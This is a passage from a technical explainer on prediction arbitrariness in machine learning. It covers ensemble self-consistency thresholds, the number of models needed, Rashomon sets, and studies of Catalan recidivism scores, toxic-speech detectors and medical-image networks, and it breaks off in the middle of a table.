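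### Chance abstentions near the threshold

An ensemble only estimates self-consistency, so whatever the value of κ, chance decides whether it abstains on cases near the threshold. Suppose 85.5% of all possible models would give a loan applicant the same label. The applicant's true self-consistency is then 0.752, just above κ = 0.75. In an ensemble of 101 models, the share giving that label has a standard deviation of about 3.5 percentage points. The ensemble needs 87 votes, or 86.1%, to return the label, so it will return it about half the time and abstain otherwise.

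The next table shows how far this problem extends on either side of the threshold.

| Share of possible models that favour the label | Chance that 101 models return a label | Chance that two ensembles of 101 differ on whether to predict | Same chance with 1,000 models each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 7% | 14% | Almost 0% |
| 82% | 17% | 28% | 0.5% |
| 85.5% | 50% | 50% | 49% |
| 88% | 77% | 35% | 1% |
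| 90% | 92% | 15% | Almost 0% |

Ten times as many models make the uncertain range about three times narrower, but don't help someone who is almost exactly at the threshold.

The ensembles will almost never return opposite labels. For this applicant, that would require at least 87 of the 101 models in one ensemble to predict a label that only 14.5% of possible models predict. Even if the possible models were evenly divided, an ensemble would reach 87 votes for either label less than once in a trillion attempts. These figures assume retraining on replicates of the same records, not on newly collected ones.

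The threshold removes contradictory labels, but whether an applicant gets a label or a referral is still partly arbitrary. How much this matters depends on how often the reviewer would reject the ensemble's label. If the reviewer would reject it for 10% of such applicants, two training runs would lead to different final decisions about 5% of the time (half of 10%), compared with about 25% for two single models. The threshold loses this advantage only if reviewers would reject the label about half the time.

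The threshold is worse for this applicant than a majority vote, because 101 models would return the same majority label almost every time. It helps people whose models are almost evenly split, for whom a majority vote could go either way. A referral is usually less harmful than a contradictory decision, so this trade-off is reasonable if the review is competent. But the near-perfect self-consistency that Cooper and colleagues report for their procedure doesn't reflect the disadvantage to applicants like this one, because they count an abstention as agreeing with either label.

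### A stricter rule

A developer who wants evidence that the true self-consistency is at least κ can use the lower confidence bound introduced earlier. For κ = 0.75 and 95% confidence, using this bound raises the required majority among 101 models from 87 votes to 93, which corresponds to an estimated self-consistency of at least 0.853.

The applicant at 85.5% would then get a label only about 4% of the time, but someone with 90% support would get one only about 31% of the time, down from 92%. An applicant would need about 91.5% support to have an even chance of getting a label. The stricter rule rarely labels people below the threshold, but it refers many who are above it. With 1,000 models, it refers far fewer of those above the threshold, because the required number of votes rises only from 854 to 873.

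This rule also sets a minimum size for the ensemble. Ten models cannot pass at κ = 0.75 even if they all agree, because ten models would be unanimous about one time in five on an input exactly at the threshold. Passing requires at least 19 unanimous models at κ = 0.75, 56 at κ = 0.9 and 116 at κ = 0.95.

### How many models are enough?

In *Arbitrary Decisions are a Hidden Cost of Differentially Private Training*, Kulynych, Hsu and colleagues (2023) derived a limit on the estimation error for any number of models. They studied training procedures that add random noise so that a model reveals little about any one person's record. They kept the training data fixed, so their models differed only because of the noise.

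Their measure of disagreement is twice the probability that two models differ. It runs from 0 to 1 and equals 2 × (1 − SC), so κ = 0.75 corresponds to a disagreement of 0.5, not 0.25. For one 56-year-old patient with a malignant tumour, they report disagreement of about 55% with weak privacy protection and 97% with strong protection. These figures correspond to self-consistencies of about 0.73 and 0.52. Subtracting them from 1 would give 0.45 and 0.03, which are impossible with two labels.

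Their estimator differs from counting pairs only in this scale. They prove that with 5,000 models, the error is at most 0.08 in disagreement, or 0.04 in self-consistency, with 95% probability. The table gives their limit, converted to self-consistency, for other ensemble sizes, next to the approximate margin of error when the true value is 0.75.

| Models | Guaranteed limit on the error in SC | Approximate 95% margin at SC = 0.75 |
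|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.48 | 0.14 |
| 101 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| 5,000 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

Self-consistency ranges only from 0.5 to 1, so the guarantee is almost uninformative with 50 models and only slightly informative with 101. But it has to hold for every possible split, and Kulynych and colleagues found it pessimistic when they compared it with the actual error for one example. The right-hand column is more realistic, though it is also a worst case, because with two labels the estimate varies most when the true self-consistency is 0.75. A margin of 0.10 is narrow enough for a curve describing a whole test set but too wide to decide whether one person is above or below the threshold.

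Kulynych and colleagues also prove that, when the same models label everyone, the number of models needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of people. Guaranteeing the same accuracy for 1,000 people at once takes about 2.9 times as many models as for one person.

Banerjee and colleagues offer some evidence that smaller ensembles can work. They used a different measure, which combines the ensemble's margin with how much each model's prediction varies when the input changes slightly. Fairly small ensembles of fine-tuned language models made nearly the same referral decisions as the full set of well-performing models. Where the decisions differed, the smaller ensembles typically sent fewer correct predictions to reviewers but let more errors through.

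### The cost of retraining

Training hundreds of models takes little compute on the small tabular datasets common in fairness research. Cooper and colleagues' runs took between 25 minutes and 5 hours 40 minutes per dataset and model type, before they parallelized the code. Large neural networks need much more compute. Kulynych and colleagues trained 5,000 logistic regressions for each privacy level on their tabular data, but only 50 neural networks on images because of the computation required.

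In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues consider bootstrap methods largely infeasible for modern machine learning. They trained 1,500 medical-image models, 50 for each combination of dataset and architecture. Each model started as a network already trained on ordinary photographs, with a new final layer, and the 50 models in each group differed only in that layer's random starting weights. This approach saves a lot of computation, but it doesn't measure how predictions would change with different patients in the training data.

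Their results also suggest that a more accurate model can reduce the number of referrals. On eye scans, a larger network raised accuracy from 86.7% to 91.1% and increased the share of cases on which all 50 models agreed by 9.9 percentage points. On chest X-rays, the larger network was no more accurate, and that share hardly changed. If κ rejects too many cases and a more accurate model is available, a developer may therefore do better to use that model than to lower κ.

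### What to do with rejected cases

Lockfisch and colleagues recommend sending cases with low agreement to experts. An agency can instead adopt a default for these cases. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) suggests resolving doubt in favour of the person concerned as one possible policy. Kulynych and colleagues warn that when the training data are private, abstaining can reveal information about the data and break the privacy guarantee. They leave open the problem of how to abstain privately.

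Another option is to draw a model at random for each case. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2025) discusses an earlier proposal to do this. It could suit low-stakes decisions that recur. If 60% of models favour a person, they would succeed about six times in ten, instead of always or never. Random selection offers much less to someone who faces a single decision about a loan or a prison term. Randomness in training does not provide this kind of random selection. As Kulynych and colleagues point out, training produces one fixed model, which then makes every decision without further randomness.

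Developers can also revise the models until they agree. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, showed that when two models disagree substantially, their disagreement can be used to prove at least one of them wrong and improve it. Their procedure, called Reconcile, works on scores:

1. Find the cases on which the two models' scores differ by more than a chosen amount.
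2. Separate those on which the first model's score is higher from those on which the second's is higher.
3. In one of these groups, compare each model's average score with the actual rate of the outcome.
4. Shift the scores of a model that is wrong on average, for that group only.
5. Repeat until few cases with large differences remain.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one model gives a group of 100 applicants an average default risk of 0.7 and another gives them 0.4. They can't both be right about the group. If 45 of the applicants defaulted, Reconcile would lower the first model's scores for the group by 0.25. Every such correction reduces the model's average squared error.

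Behzad and colleagues ran Reconcile 4,517 times on pairs of similarly accurate models. It finished within seven rounds every time, and disagreement nearly always fell to zero. But they counted two scores as disagreeing only if the scores were more than 0.2 apart. Scores of 0.45 and 0.55 would therefore count as agreeing, although they produce opposite labels at a cutoff of 0.5.

To combine more than two models, Behzad and colleagues reconciled a pair, kept one of the two, reconciled it with the next model, and so on. This gave an average squared error 0.032 lower than a majority vote did. Part of that advantage may come from the measure, which penalizes a vote for returning only 0 or 1 instead of a score. The result also depended on the order of the models. On the Adult data, one order gave an error of 0.155 and another 0.146. Some arbitrariness therefore remains in the choice of order, and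 a developer would have to rerun the procedure with many orders to find out how much.

*Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) proves that several training methods, including gradient boosting (which adds simple models one after another), can make independently trained models agree as closely as the developer wants. It measures agreement by the average squared difference between numerical predictions, so models that agree closely can still assign opposite labels to a case near a cutoff.

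Reconcile is most useful when the models disagree about a large group whose outcomes are known, because those outcomes can show which model is wrong. It cannot do this for one unusual applicant. If two models end up giving that person a score of 0.51, they will return the same label, but the outcome will be as hard to predict as before. An agency that abstains when it considers the evidence too weak would still have reason to refer the case.

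## Which set of models should have to agree?

A person's self-consistency can differ between learning processes. For example, logistic regression with the usual penalty on large weights has a single best solution for a given training set, and a solver that runs to completion finds it whatever the random seed. Every defendant in COMPAS would therefore have a self-consistency of 1 across seeds. But when Cooper and colleagues used the same method on bootstrap replicates of COMPAS, about 23% of defendants had a self-consistency below 0.75.

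The right comparison depends on the practical question.

| Models compared | Question the comparison answers |
|---|---|
| Same training data, new random seeds | Would running the training code again change this person's label? |
| Bootstrap replicates | Would the label change if the agency's records had happened to cover other people? |
| Rashomon set | Could the agency have picked an equally good model that decides differently? |

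### New seeds or new data

Researchers who work with neural networks often vary only the seed. Lockfisch and colleagues did this in their medical-imaging study, citing earlier work in which networks trained on the full dataset with different seeds outperformed networks trained on replicates. The seed affects several things at once. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) separates them and reports that the random initial weights often produce more disagreement in predictions.

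Changing only the random seed can't show whether a label depends on which people were in the training data. *Observational Multiplicity* (2025) studies the disagreement that comes from sampling the data, and examines whether a rule for choosing one model resolves disagreement or only hides it. A bank with a strict tie-breaking rule will always pick the same model from the same records. If it had collected a different sample of customers, the same rule could have picked a model that rejects an applicant it now accepts.

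Any two bootstrap replicates share about 40% of the original records, as *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) notes, but they can still approximate new samples well. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) tested this on synthetic data, where new samples can be generated as needed. The experiment compared 10,000 decision trees, each trained on a new sample of 8,000 points, with trees trained on bootstrap replicates of a single sample. As few as 200 bootstrap trees gave a good approximation of how often the trees trained on new samples conflicted. This is encouraging, but the data had only two features, so it doesn't show that the approximation would be as good on real records.

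If an agency's next model will have both new data and a new seed, the researcher should vary both.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

Predictive multiplicity occurs when similarly accurate models give different predictions for the same case. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) measures it over all linear classifiers whose training error is within a chosen tolerance of a baseline model's. Researchers now usually call such a collection a Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which several people give credible but incompatible accounts of the same crime.

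Marx and colleagues searched for these models with an optimization program instead of sampling them by retraining. For each person, the program found the most accurate linear classifier that gives that person the opposite label from the baseline. If that classifier's error is within the tolerance, at least one acceptable model gives the person a different label. Ambiguity is the share of people for whom such a model exists. A second measure, discrepancy, is the largest share of labels that would change if the agency replaced the baseline with one other model from the set.

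On COMPAS, with a tolerance of one percentage point, ambiguity was 44% and discrepancy 17%. Marx and colleagues then tried a less computationally demanding method, fitting 1,100 logistic regressions with different penalties. This gave an ambiguity of only 10% and a discrepancy of 7%, because changing the penalties produces only a small part of the set of models within that tolerance. A pool of trained models can therefore reveal multiplicity but can't rule it out.

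Ambiguity counts a person if even one acceptable model disagrees with the baseline, however unlikely a developer is to train that model. Marx and colleagues searched for a model that would reverse one defendant's label, and found one that had the same error rate as the baseline and agreed with it on almost everyone. The existence of such a model is relevant to a defendant who wants to contest a decision, but it is weak evidence of how often retraining would reverse the label, which self-consistency estimates.

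### Measures that need a baseline

Ambiguity and discrepancy compare every model with the baseline, while pairwise disagreement compares the models with one another. Suppose models A, B and C label 100 loan applicants and make 20, 18 and 22 errors respectively. B differs from A on ten applicants and C differs from A on ten others, so B and C differ from each other on 20.

| Baseline and models compared | Ambiguity | Discrepancy | Mean pairwise disagreement |
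|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline A, all three models | 20% | 10% | 13.3% |
| Baseline B, all three models | 20% | 20% | 13.3% |
| Baseline B, only models within two points of B's error | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Switching the baseline from A to B doubles the discrepancy from 10% to 20%, because B disagrees with C on twice as many applicants as A does. The mean pairwise disagreement doesn't change, because it is the average of 10%, 10% and 20% under either baseline. Ambiguity doesn't change either if the pool stays the same, because it counts every applicant on whom the three models don't all agree.

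Ambiguity does change when the baseline determines which models are in the set. Banerjee and colleagues define their Rashomon set this way, relative to a reference model with satisfactory performance. With a tolerance of two percentage points, the set includes all three models if A is the baseline, but excludes C if B is. Pairwise disagreement then changes too, although its formula contains no baseline. Measuring disagreement in pairs therefore removes the need for a baseline only if the researcher can also choose the set without one.

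### Recidivism scores in Catalonia

In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) calculated self-consistency for a pool of similarly accurate models. They studied RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to support decisions about parole and prison conditions. RisCanvi uses 43 features of a prisoner's history and situation to rate their risk of returning to prison as low, medium or high.

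Officials apply complex legal rules by hand to determine who has reoffended, so RisCanvi's training data are small and often out of date. Singh and Castillo turned the rules into an algorithm and checked its output against the official labels for releases from 2010 to 2015. They then used it to label 17,542 releases from 2010 to 2019, about 17 times as many as in RisCanvi's training data. After 39% of these releases, the person committed a new crime within five years and went back to prison for it.

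Singh and Castillo's models are scoring systems that add up whole-number points, and a worse record can never lower the score. An optimization program first looked for an accurate scoring system. It then searched the systems whose error was within one percentage point of the first one's for those with the smallest gaps in error rates between groups defined by age, sex and nationality. They ran the program ten times with different seeds, which produced a pool of 78 models, and tested these on 1,881 people released in 2019.

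Self-consistency is defined as before, except that the two models come from this finite pool, with every model equally likely. On average, two models agreed on 91% of people, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70%. All the disagreement was therefore about the remaining 30% or so, whose self-consistency must have averaged about 0.7, roughly the value for an 82–18 split. Most of these people had scores close to the cutoff.

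### The lowest possible agreement

To judge whether 91% is high, Singh and Castillo derived the lowest average self-consistency that models with given error rates can have. Suppose r of K models mislabel a person. With two labels, the other K − r models all give the correct one, so r(K − r) pairs of models disagree. The average of r over everyone is K times the models' average error rate, a number they call μ.

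The average number of disagreeing pairs is K times the average of r, minus the average of r². Since the error rate fixes the average of r, disagreement is greatest when the average of r² is as small as possible. This happens when the same number of models mislabel every person. If μ isn't a whole number, the closest arrangement has some people with the whole number just below μ and the rest with the one just above. Writing δ for the fractional part of μ gives

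average SC ≥ 1 − 2 × (μ(K − μ) − δ(1 − δ)) ÷ (K(K − 1))

For example, suppose five models label five people and each model makes two errors, an error rate of 40%. If exactly two models mislabel each person, every vote is 3–2 and self-consistency is 0.4, which is the bound. If all five models mislabel the same two people, they agree about everyone and self-consistency is 1.

The bound assumes two labels and a known average error rate on the cases in question. It applies to any finite pool of models, whether or not they belong to a Rashomon set. Membership adds only a cap on the average error. This cap lets a researcher calculate a bound before training the models, but only for the dataset that defines the set. The bound is 0.54 for 78 models with an average error rate of 35%, which is about the test error of the study's scoring systems before the search for smaller group gaps.

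Agreement could be as low as 0.54 only if about 27 of the 78 models were wrong about each person. In practice, some people have records that almost any sensible model labels correctly, while others do the opposite of what their records suggest, so most models get them wrong. Singh and Castillo found that their models' errors largely overlapped, even though the points assigned to each feature varied considerably between models. They suggest that the rule about worse records and the search for small gaps between groups may have contributed by excluding models that would have disagreed more.

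The result covers only the 78 models that Singh and Castillo's search found. All of them learned from the same records, so the 91% doesn't show what would happen with other training data. Singh and Castillo leave open whether some acceptable model outside the pool would reverse a given person's label. On COMPAS, Marx and colleagues found more than four times as much ambiguity with a full search as with a trained pool, which is a reason to expect that some would.

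### Giving each person the lowest score

Singh and Castillo propose resolving disagreement by giving each person the lowest risk score that any of the 78 models assigns, so a person counts as a likely reoffender only if all the models agree. They base this on the legal principle that doubt should favor the defendant, and argue that a prisoner who can't see the models has no practical way to contest a score.

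| Rule, tested on 2019 releases | Accuracy | Non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | Reoffenders missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi as used | 71.5% | 5.2% | 84.3% |
| Single scoring system, average of ten | 64.6% | 43.0% | 17.0% |
| Lowest score in the pool | 71.2% | 27.8% | 31.1% |

Compared with a single scoring system, the rule wrongly flags about 200 fewer people and misses about 77 more reoffenders. Part of this gain comes from the training data. For releases from 2015 to 2018, the five-year period hadn't ended when the 2019 group left prison, so the training set could include people who had already reoffended but not those who hadn't. Reoffenders made up about 55% of the training set but 29% of the test set. Models trained on such data tend to predict reoffending too often, and any rule that lowers the scores will correct some of that. The rule did better than a majority vote, a random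 choice of model and a highest-score rule, but raising a single model's cutoff might have achieved a similar result.

The lowest-score rule is also far more sensitive to the choice of models than a self-consistency threshold is. If 77 models predict that someone will reoffend and one doesn't, self-consistency is 0.974, and a system with κ = 0.75 would return "will reoffend". The lowest-score rule would return the opposite label because of that one model. Adding models can lower people's scores but never raise them, so an agency that adopts the rule has to justify the size and membership of its pool.

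### The same agreement in content moderation

*Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (Gomez, Machado and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of toxic-speech detectors, reported almost the same level of agreement but drew a much more alarming conclusion. The researchers fine-tuned (further trained) 40 copies of a small language model to label texts as toxic or not. The copies differed only in the random seed, which set the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the training examples. The researchers kept the 35 copies whose error was close enough to that of a publicly available detector and ran them on four collections of texts. They then repeated the experiment with a second model, keeping 16 of 20 copies.

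| Models | Texts with any disagreement | Mean pairwise disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| First detector, 35 versions | 34.2% | 8.3% |
| Second detector, 16 versions | 23.9% | 6.9% |
| Catalan scoring systems, 78 models | About 30% | 9% |

Gomez and colleagues call arbitrary decisions "rampant" and compare the system to a judge who flips a coin in 34% of cases. Singh and Castillo call the disagreement limited. Their figures are similar, and the descriptions differ mostly because Gomez and colleagues emphasize the share of cases with any dissent, while Singh and Castillo emphasize how much the average pair of models disagrees. The coin comparison overstates the problem, since Gomez and colleagues themselves calculate that the average contested text splits the models about 86 to 14, and a fair coin would split them evenly. But one text in three is still a large share to have a label that depends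 at all on the seed.

The models disagreed more on texts that human annotators had also disagreed about, but they still disagreed on some that the annotators had labeled unanimously. Disagreement also varied with the group being attacked. For the first detector, about 35% of texts attacking LGBTQ people received conflicting labels, compared with about 30% of texts attacking women or men.

These results also help explain why the Catalan models agreed so much more than the bound requires. The public detector was right on only 58% to 68% of texts in three of the four collections, yet its retrained counterparts agreed with each other more than 91% of the time. The retrained models had no fairness requirement or rule about the direction of each feature's effect. Evidently, models that share training data and a starting model can make overlapping errors even without such constraints.

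### When independently trained models must agree

Singh and Castillo's bound uses only error rates, so it allows inaccurate models to disagree a great deal. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* obtains much stronger guarantees for numerical predictions by also considering how much a larger model would improve on the ones being compared. Its guarantees apply to models trained on separate samples from the same source by developers who don't coordinate.

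The proofs start from an identity about the average of two models' predictions. If error means average squared error, then

average squared difference = 2 × (error of model 1 + error of model 2 − 2 × error of their average)

Suppose a person defaults, and two models had given them risk scores of 0.5 and 0.7. The models' squared errors are 0.25 and 0.09, and the average score, 0.6, has a squared error of 0.16. The formula gives 2 × (0.34 − 0.32), or 0.04, which is the square of the 0.2 difference between the scores. So when averaging two models barely reduces the error, their predictions must be close to each other.

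The average of two neural networks of a given size is a network of twice that size, and the average of two decision trees is a tree of twice the depth. The averaged model doesn't have to be built. If doubling the size would hardly reduce the lowest achievable error, two models that are each near the best for their size must nearly agree. Stacking combines k separately trained models by regression, and the expected squared difference between the predictions of two independently built stacks is at most four times the drop in error from doubling k. For example, if going from 50 to 100 models reduces the squared error from 0.150 to 0.149, the expected squared difference between two stacks of 50 is at most 0.004, which corresponds to a typical difference in score of at most about 0.06.

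A developer can use this by repeatedly doubling the model's size until the error levels off. The models don't have to be accurate, since the error can level off at a high value. But the guarantees for networks and trees require training that comes close to the lowest possible error for the model's size, which ordinary training may not achieve.

### Should only accurate models count?

Cooper and colleagues place no accuracy condition on their models because they want to describe whatever the learning process produces. They observe that research on Rashomon sets usually aims to select a single model with some further merit, such as fairness, but they think this only moves the arbitrariness into the selection. Because they always use an ensemble, they need a rule for when to predict but not for which model is best. They also point out that a task may be impossible to get right for many people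 while the models are still highly consistent about others, for whom a prediction may be worthwhile.

The argument for a condition on which models must agree is that a model nobody would deploy poses no risk. Ganesh and colleagues define the study of multiplicity by its focus on "good models", the ones that pass a developer's selection criteria. If a training run fails and the developer would discard the resulting model, that model's disagreement is irrelevant to the decision an applicant faces.

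The accuracy condition often excludes few models when they all come from a single training procedure. Gomez and colleagues discarded 5 of 40 models in one case and 4 of 20 in another. The condition matters more when a pool mixes different types of model, but researchers have no standard way to set the tolerance, so the choice is arbitrary. A stricter standard also does not necessarily increase agreement. Ganesh and colleagues note that removing models from a set can never raise ambiguity but can raise or lower self-consistency. For example, if ten models split 9–1, self-consistency is 0.8. If four of the nine then fail the accuracy standard, the vote becomes 5–1 and self-consistency falls to 0.67.

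The two positions are compatible if the researcher treats the accuracy check as part of the learning process. Suppose a bank retrains until a model reaches 80% accuracy on held-out data, then deploys that model. It never deploys a model that fails the check, so only models that pass should count towards an applicant's self-consistency. If the bank instead deploys the first model it trains, whatever its accuracy, models that would fail the check should count too.

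## Does high self-consistency mean that a prediction is correct?

Self-consistency can't show that a prediction is correct, because the calculation never uses the true label. If all 101 models predict that a loan applicant will default, the applicant's self-consistency is 1 whether they later default or repay.

Averages over a test set have the same limitation. Since disagreement can't exceed twice the error, an average disagreement of 10% implies an average error of at least 5%, but it sets no upper limit on the error. To estimate accuracy from agreement, a researcher also has to assume something about how the models' errors are distributed.

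### When disagreement matches error

For some image classifiers, the average disagreement between two models is close to their average error. Nakkiran and Bansal noticed this in 2020 for models trained on separate datasets. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, found that it is also approximately true for networks trained on the same data with different random seeds. The table gives their results for networks trained on 10,000 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes.

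| What differed between the networks | Mean test error | Mean pairwise disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and initial weights | 33.6% | 34.8% |
| Training data only | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Initial weights only | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of the training examples only | 33.5% | 30.2% |

Disagreement also tracked small differences in error between networks of different widths and depths. If this held everywhere, a developer could estimate a model's accuracy by training a second copy and comparing the two on unlabeled cases.

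Jiang and colleagues proved that average disagreement between models equals their average error if the ensemble is calibrated. Calibrated here means that the share of models voting for a label, rather than one model's score, matches how often that label is correct. For example, among the cases where 80% of the possible models choose a label, 80% must have that label.

Suppose a two-label task has 100 cases where 80% of models vote for the same label, and that label is right in 80 of them. Two models disagree on each case with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32%. A model errs 20% of the time on the 80 cases where the majority is right and 80% of the time on the other 20. That gives an average of 16 errors in each group, for an error rate of 32%, the same as the disagreement rate. The calculation works for any vote share, as long as the majority is right that often. If this holds across the whole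 dataset, the average error rate equals the average disagreement rate.

Disagreement and error are not equal for any individual in this example. Error is 20% on the 80 cases with a correct majority and 80% on the other 20, while disagreement is 32% in both groups. Average disagreement equals average error only because the two differences cancel. Jiang and colleagues note that Nakkiran and Bansal had found the same pattern in real data, with disagreement above error on many cases and below it on many others. An applicant who learns that two models disagree on 32% of cases like theirs still doesn't know which of the two groups they are in.

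The calibration condition also assumes that the models never all make the same error. When all the possible models choose the same label, calibration requires that label to be correct in 100% of such cases, so even one shared error violates the condition.

Such violations can be large. In the selective-ensemble experiments described earlier, 24 networks trained with different seeds all agreed on all but 8.2% of the Taiwanese Credit cases. The average pair therefore disagreed on at most 4.3% of all cases, which would require a 12-to-12 split on every disputed case, but the networks' error rate was about 18%.

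### Can a developer check the condition?

Checking whether an ensemble is calibrated on new data requires labels for those data, and a developer who has the labels can measure the error directly. *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (Kirsch and Gal, 2022) calls the method circular for this reason. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge the problem but think calibration may be a safe assumption when the new data resemble the training data.

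Kirsch and Gal tested that assumption with 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10. They first measured calibration on the images where the networks disagreed least, then gradually added images where they disagreed more. Calibration got worse as these images were added, even on CIFAR-10's own test set, and was worse overall on a related dataset that included images from another source. Under the theorem, the gap between disagreement and error can be no larger than the calibration error, so the bound is loosest where the networks disagree most.

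They also argue that the theorem is less surprising than it looks. Average disagreement is the error rate the ensemble would have if its vote shares were the true probabilities of the labels. In a calibrated ensemble, the vote shares match those probabilities on average, so the equality between disagreement and error follows almost immediately.

The observed link between disagreement and error is harder to dismiss. In the same experiment, error rose almost linearly with disagreement, and the gap between them stayed nearly constant while calibration deteriorated. Kirsch and Gal accept that calibration doesn't explain this. *ODP-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of methods for predicting accuracy on unfamiliar data, reports a similar result. On two image datasets where calibration failed, ranking models by agreement still closely matched ranking them by accuracy, with rank correlations of 0.93 and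 0.98 (1 would be a perfect match). The correlation was higher on the dataset with the worse calibration.

A good ranking can help a developer choose between models, but it doesn't give their error rates. Jiang and colleagues also found exceptions when they trained networks on one style of picture and tested them on another. For networks that had already learned from a large collection of photographs, disagreement roughly matched error for most pairs of styles, but not when they were trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches, or trained on sketches and tested on photographs.

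### Disagreement and avoidable error

Nikolaou proved that disagreement is related to excess error, the part of a model's error that the best possible classifier would avoid. The result holds when there are two labels, the models are trained on independent samples, and the main prediction is the best label for every case.

Suppose 90% of people with a certain record repay their loans. The best prediction is "will repay", which is wrong for 10% of them. If 20% of the possible models predict "will default", those models are wrong for 90% of them. The average error across all the models is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 90% = 26%, which is 16 percentage points more than the error of the best prediction. This difference is the excess error.

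The proof generalizes this calculation. Here, choosing the other label instead of the best one raises the error rate by 80 points (90% minus 10%), and 20% of the models do so, which gives the 16 points of excess error. With two labels, pairwise disagreement is always between one and two times the share of models outside the majority (32% here). Choosing the other label can't raise the error rate by more than 100 points, so the excess error can't exceed the disagreement. If the best label is more likely than the other by at least some minimum amount on every case, the excess error is also at least half that amount times the disagreement, or 12.8 points in the example.

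If all the models predicted "will repay", disagreement and excess error would fall to zero, but the predictions would still be wrong for 10% of these people. To identify that 10%, the developer would need information that distinguishes them from the people who repay, which a larger ensemble or a higher κ would not provide.

A simulation by Nikolaou shows how far disagreement can fall below error. The labels contained enough random noise that no classifier could get below 15% error. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training record, had 30% disagreement and 27% error. It reproduces the noise in the labels, so its predictions vary about as much as the outcomes do, and Jiang and colleagues' equality nearly holds. A random forest had 15.4% error but only 1.4% disagreement. Using disagreement to estimate the forest's error would have understated it by a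 factor of 11, though the low disagreement correctly indicated that little of the error was avoidable.

These figures come from comparing models trained on different samples. Training the nearest-neighbour classifier involves no randomness, so two copies trained on the same records would always make the same predictions, and their error would still be 27%. Agreement across random seeds is therefore weaker evidence of accuracy than agreement across samples.

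The assumption that the main prediction is the better label matters just as much. When most models choose the worse label, Nikolaou's decomposition gives an excess error of at least half the maximum possible for that case, however stable the predictions are. In the loan example, if 80% of the models predicted "will default", the excess error would be 64 points and the disagreement would still be 32%. Checking this assumption also requires information about the outcomes.

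### Shared errors in medical images

Lockfisch and colleagues trained 1,500 networks, which provide a test on five kinds of medical image: abdominal CT scans, blood cells, breast ultrasounds, retinal scans and chest X-rays. The main experiments used four network designs, with 50 models for each combination of design and image type. Within each group of 50, the researchers found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between the best model and the others, except for two of the CT models.

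They measured agreement by counting pairs, exactly as self-consistency does, but then adjusted for the number of possible labels:

normalized agreement = (SC − lowest possible SC) ÷ (1 − lowest possible SC)

Self-consistency is lowest when the models are divided as evenly as possible among the labels. The normalized value is 0 for that split and 1 for a unanimous vote. Suppose 40 of 50 models choose one label and the other ten all choose another, so self-consistency is 0.673. With two possible labels, the minimum is 0.490 and the normalized value is 0.36. With eight labels, the minimum is 0.108 and the normalized value is 0.63.

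The chance that two models disagree is 32.7% in both cases. A developer who switches to the normalized measure must also change the threshold, because κ = 0.75 corresponds to a normalized value of 0.5 in a two-label task with a large ensemble.

At least two of the 50 models disagreed on 1.2% of the blood-cell images with one network design, and on 50% of the breast ultrasounds with another. The ultrasound dataset was much smaller, with 546 training images and 156 test images, so the 50% is 78 images. But the average pair of models disagreed on only about 11% of the ultrasounds.

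The table compares error with disagreement for one of the designs, EfficientNetB2.

| Images | Mean error of single models | Mean pairwise disagreement | Labels from one ensemble of ten that a second ensemble also returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | 0.9% | 0.6% | 99.5% |
| Abdominal CT | 6.4% | 4.1% | 97.6% |
| Retinal scans | 11.9% | 4.7% | 97.0% |
| Breast ultrasound | 11.5% | 10.6% | 87.0% |
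| Chest X-rays | At least 16.4% | 2.7% | 98.5% |

Lockfisch and colleagues cite the result of Jiang and colleagues and say that networks like their own are naturally well calibrated. Their figures fit the equality between error and disagreement for breast ultrasound but not for retinal scans or chest X-rays. On the X-rays, the error of even the most accurate of the 50 models was about six times the average disagreement between pairs of models.

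The difference between error and disagreement also gives a minimum for the share of cases where the majority is wrong. When the majority label is correct, the average model's error on that case can't exceed the pairwise disagreement. If error exceeds disagreement over a whole dataset, the excess must come from cases where the majority is wrong, and these must make up at least that share of the data. For the X-rays, the majority label was therefore wrong on at least 13.7% of the findings (16.4% error minus 2.7% disagreement).

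The training labels may explain some of these errors. Where the X-ray data recorded a finding as uncertain, the researchers counted it as present for three of the five conditions they tested and absent for the other two. If that rule was often wrong, all the models would have learned the same mistake.

Lockfisch and colleagues then formed ensembles of two, five and ten models that returned a label only when every member agreed. Larger ensembles abstained more often, but a larger share of the labels they returned was correct. Agreement was generally higher between ensembles than between single models. The main exceptions were two of the designs on breast ultrasound, where agreement fell from about 90% to 87% or 88% with ensembles of ten. Those figures probably understate stability, because a label counts as repeated only if the second ensemble also returns one, and it often abstained on ultrasounds.

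On the X-rays, the ensembles became more consistent, but their members still agreed unanimously on some wrong labels. Lockfisch and colleagues conclude that "ensemble agreement should not be conflated with correctness".

### Why the error rate levels off

Raising κ removes errors on cases where the models disagree, but not errors they all share. The following example uses invented numbers for 1,000 cases in a two-label task with a large ensemble.

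| Share of models choosing the majority label | Self-consistency | Cases | Wrong majority labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.505 | 100 | 45 |
| 75% | 0.625 | 100 | 28 |
| 90% | 0.82 | 100 | 15 |
| 95% | 0.905 | 100 | 9 |
| 100% | 1 | 600 | 36 |

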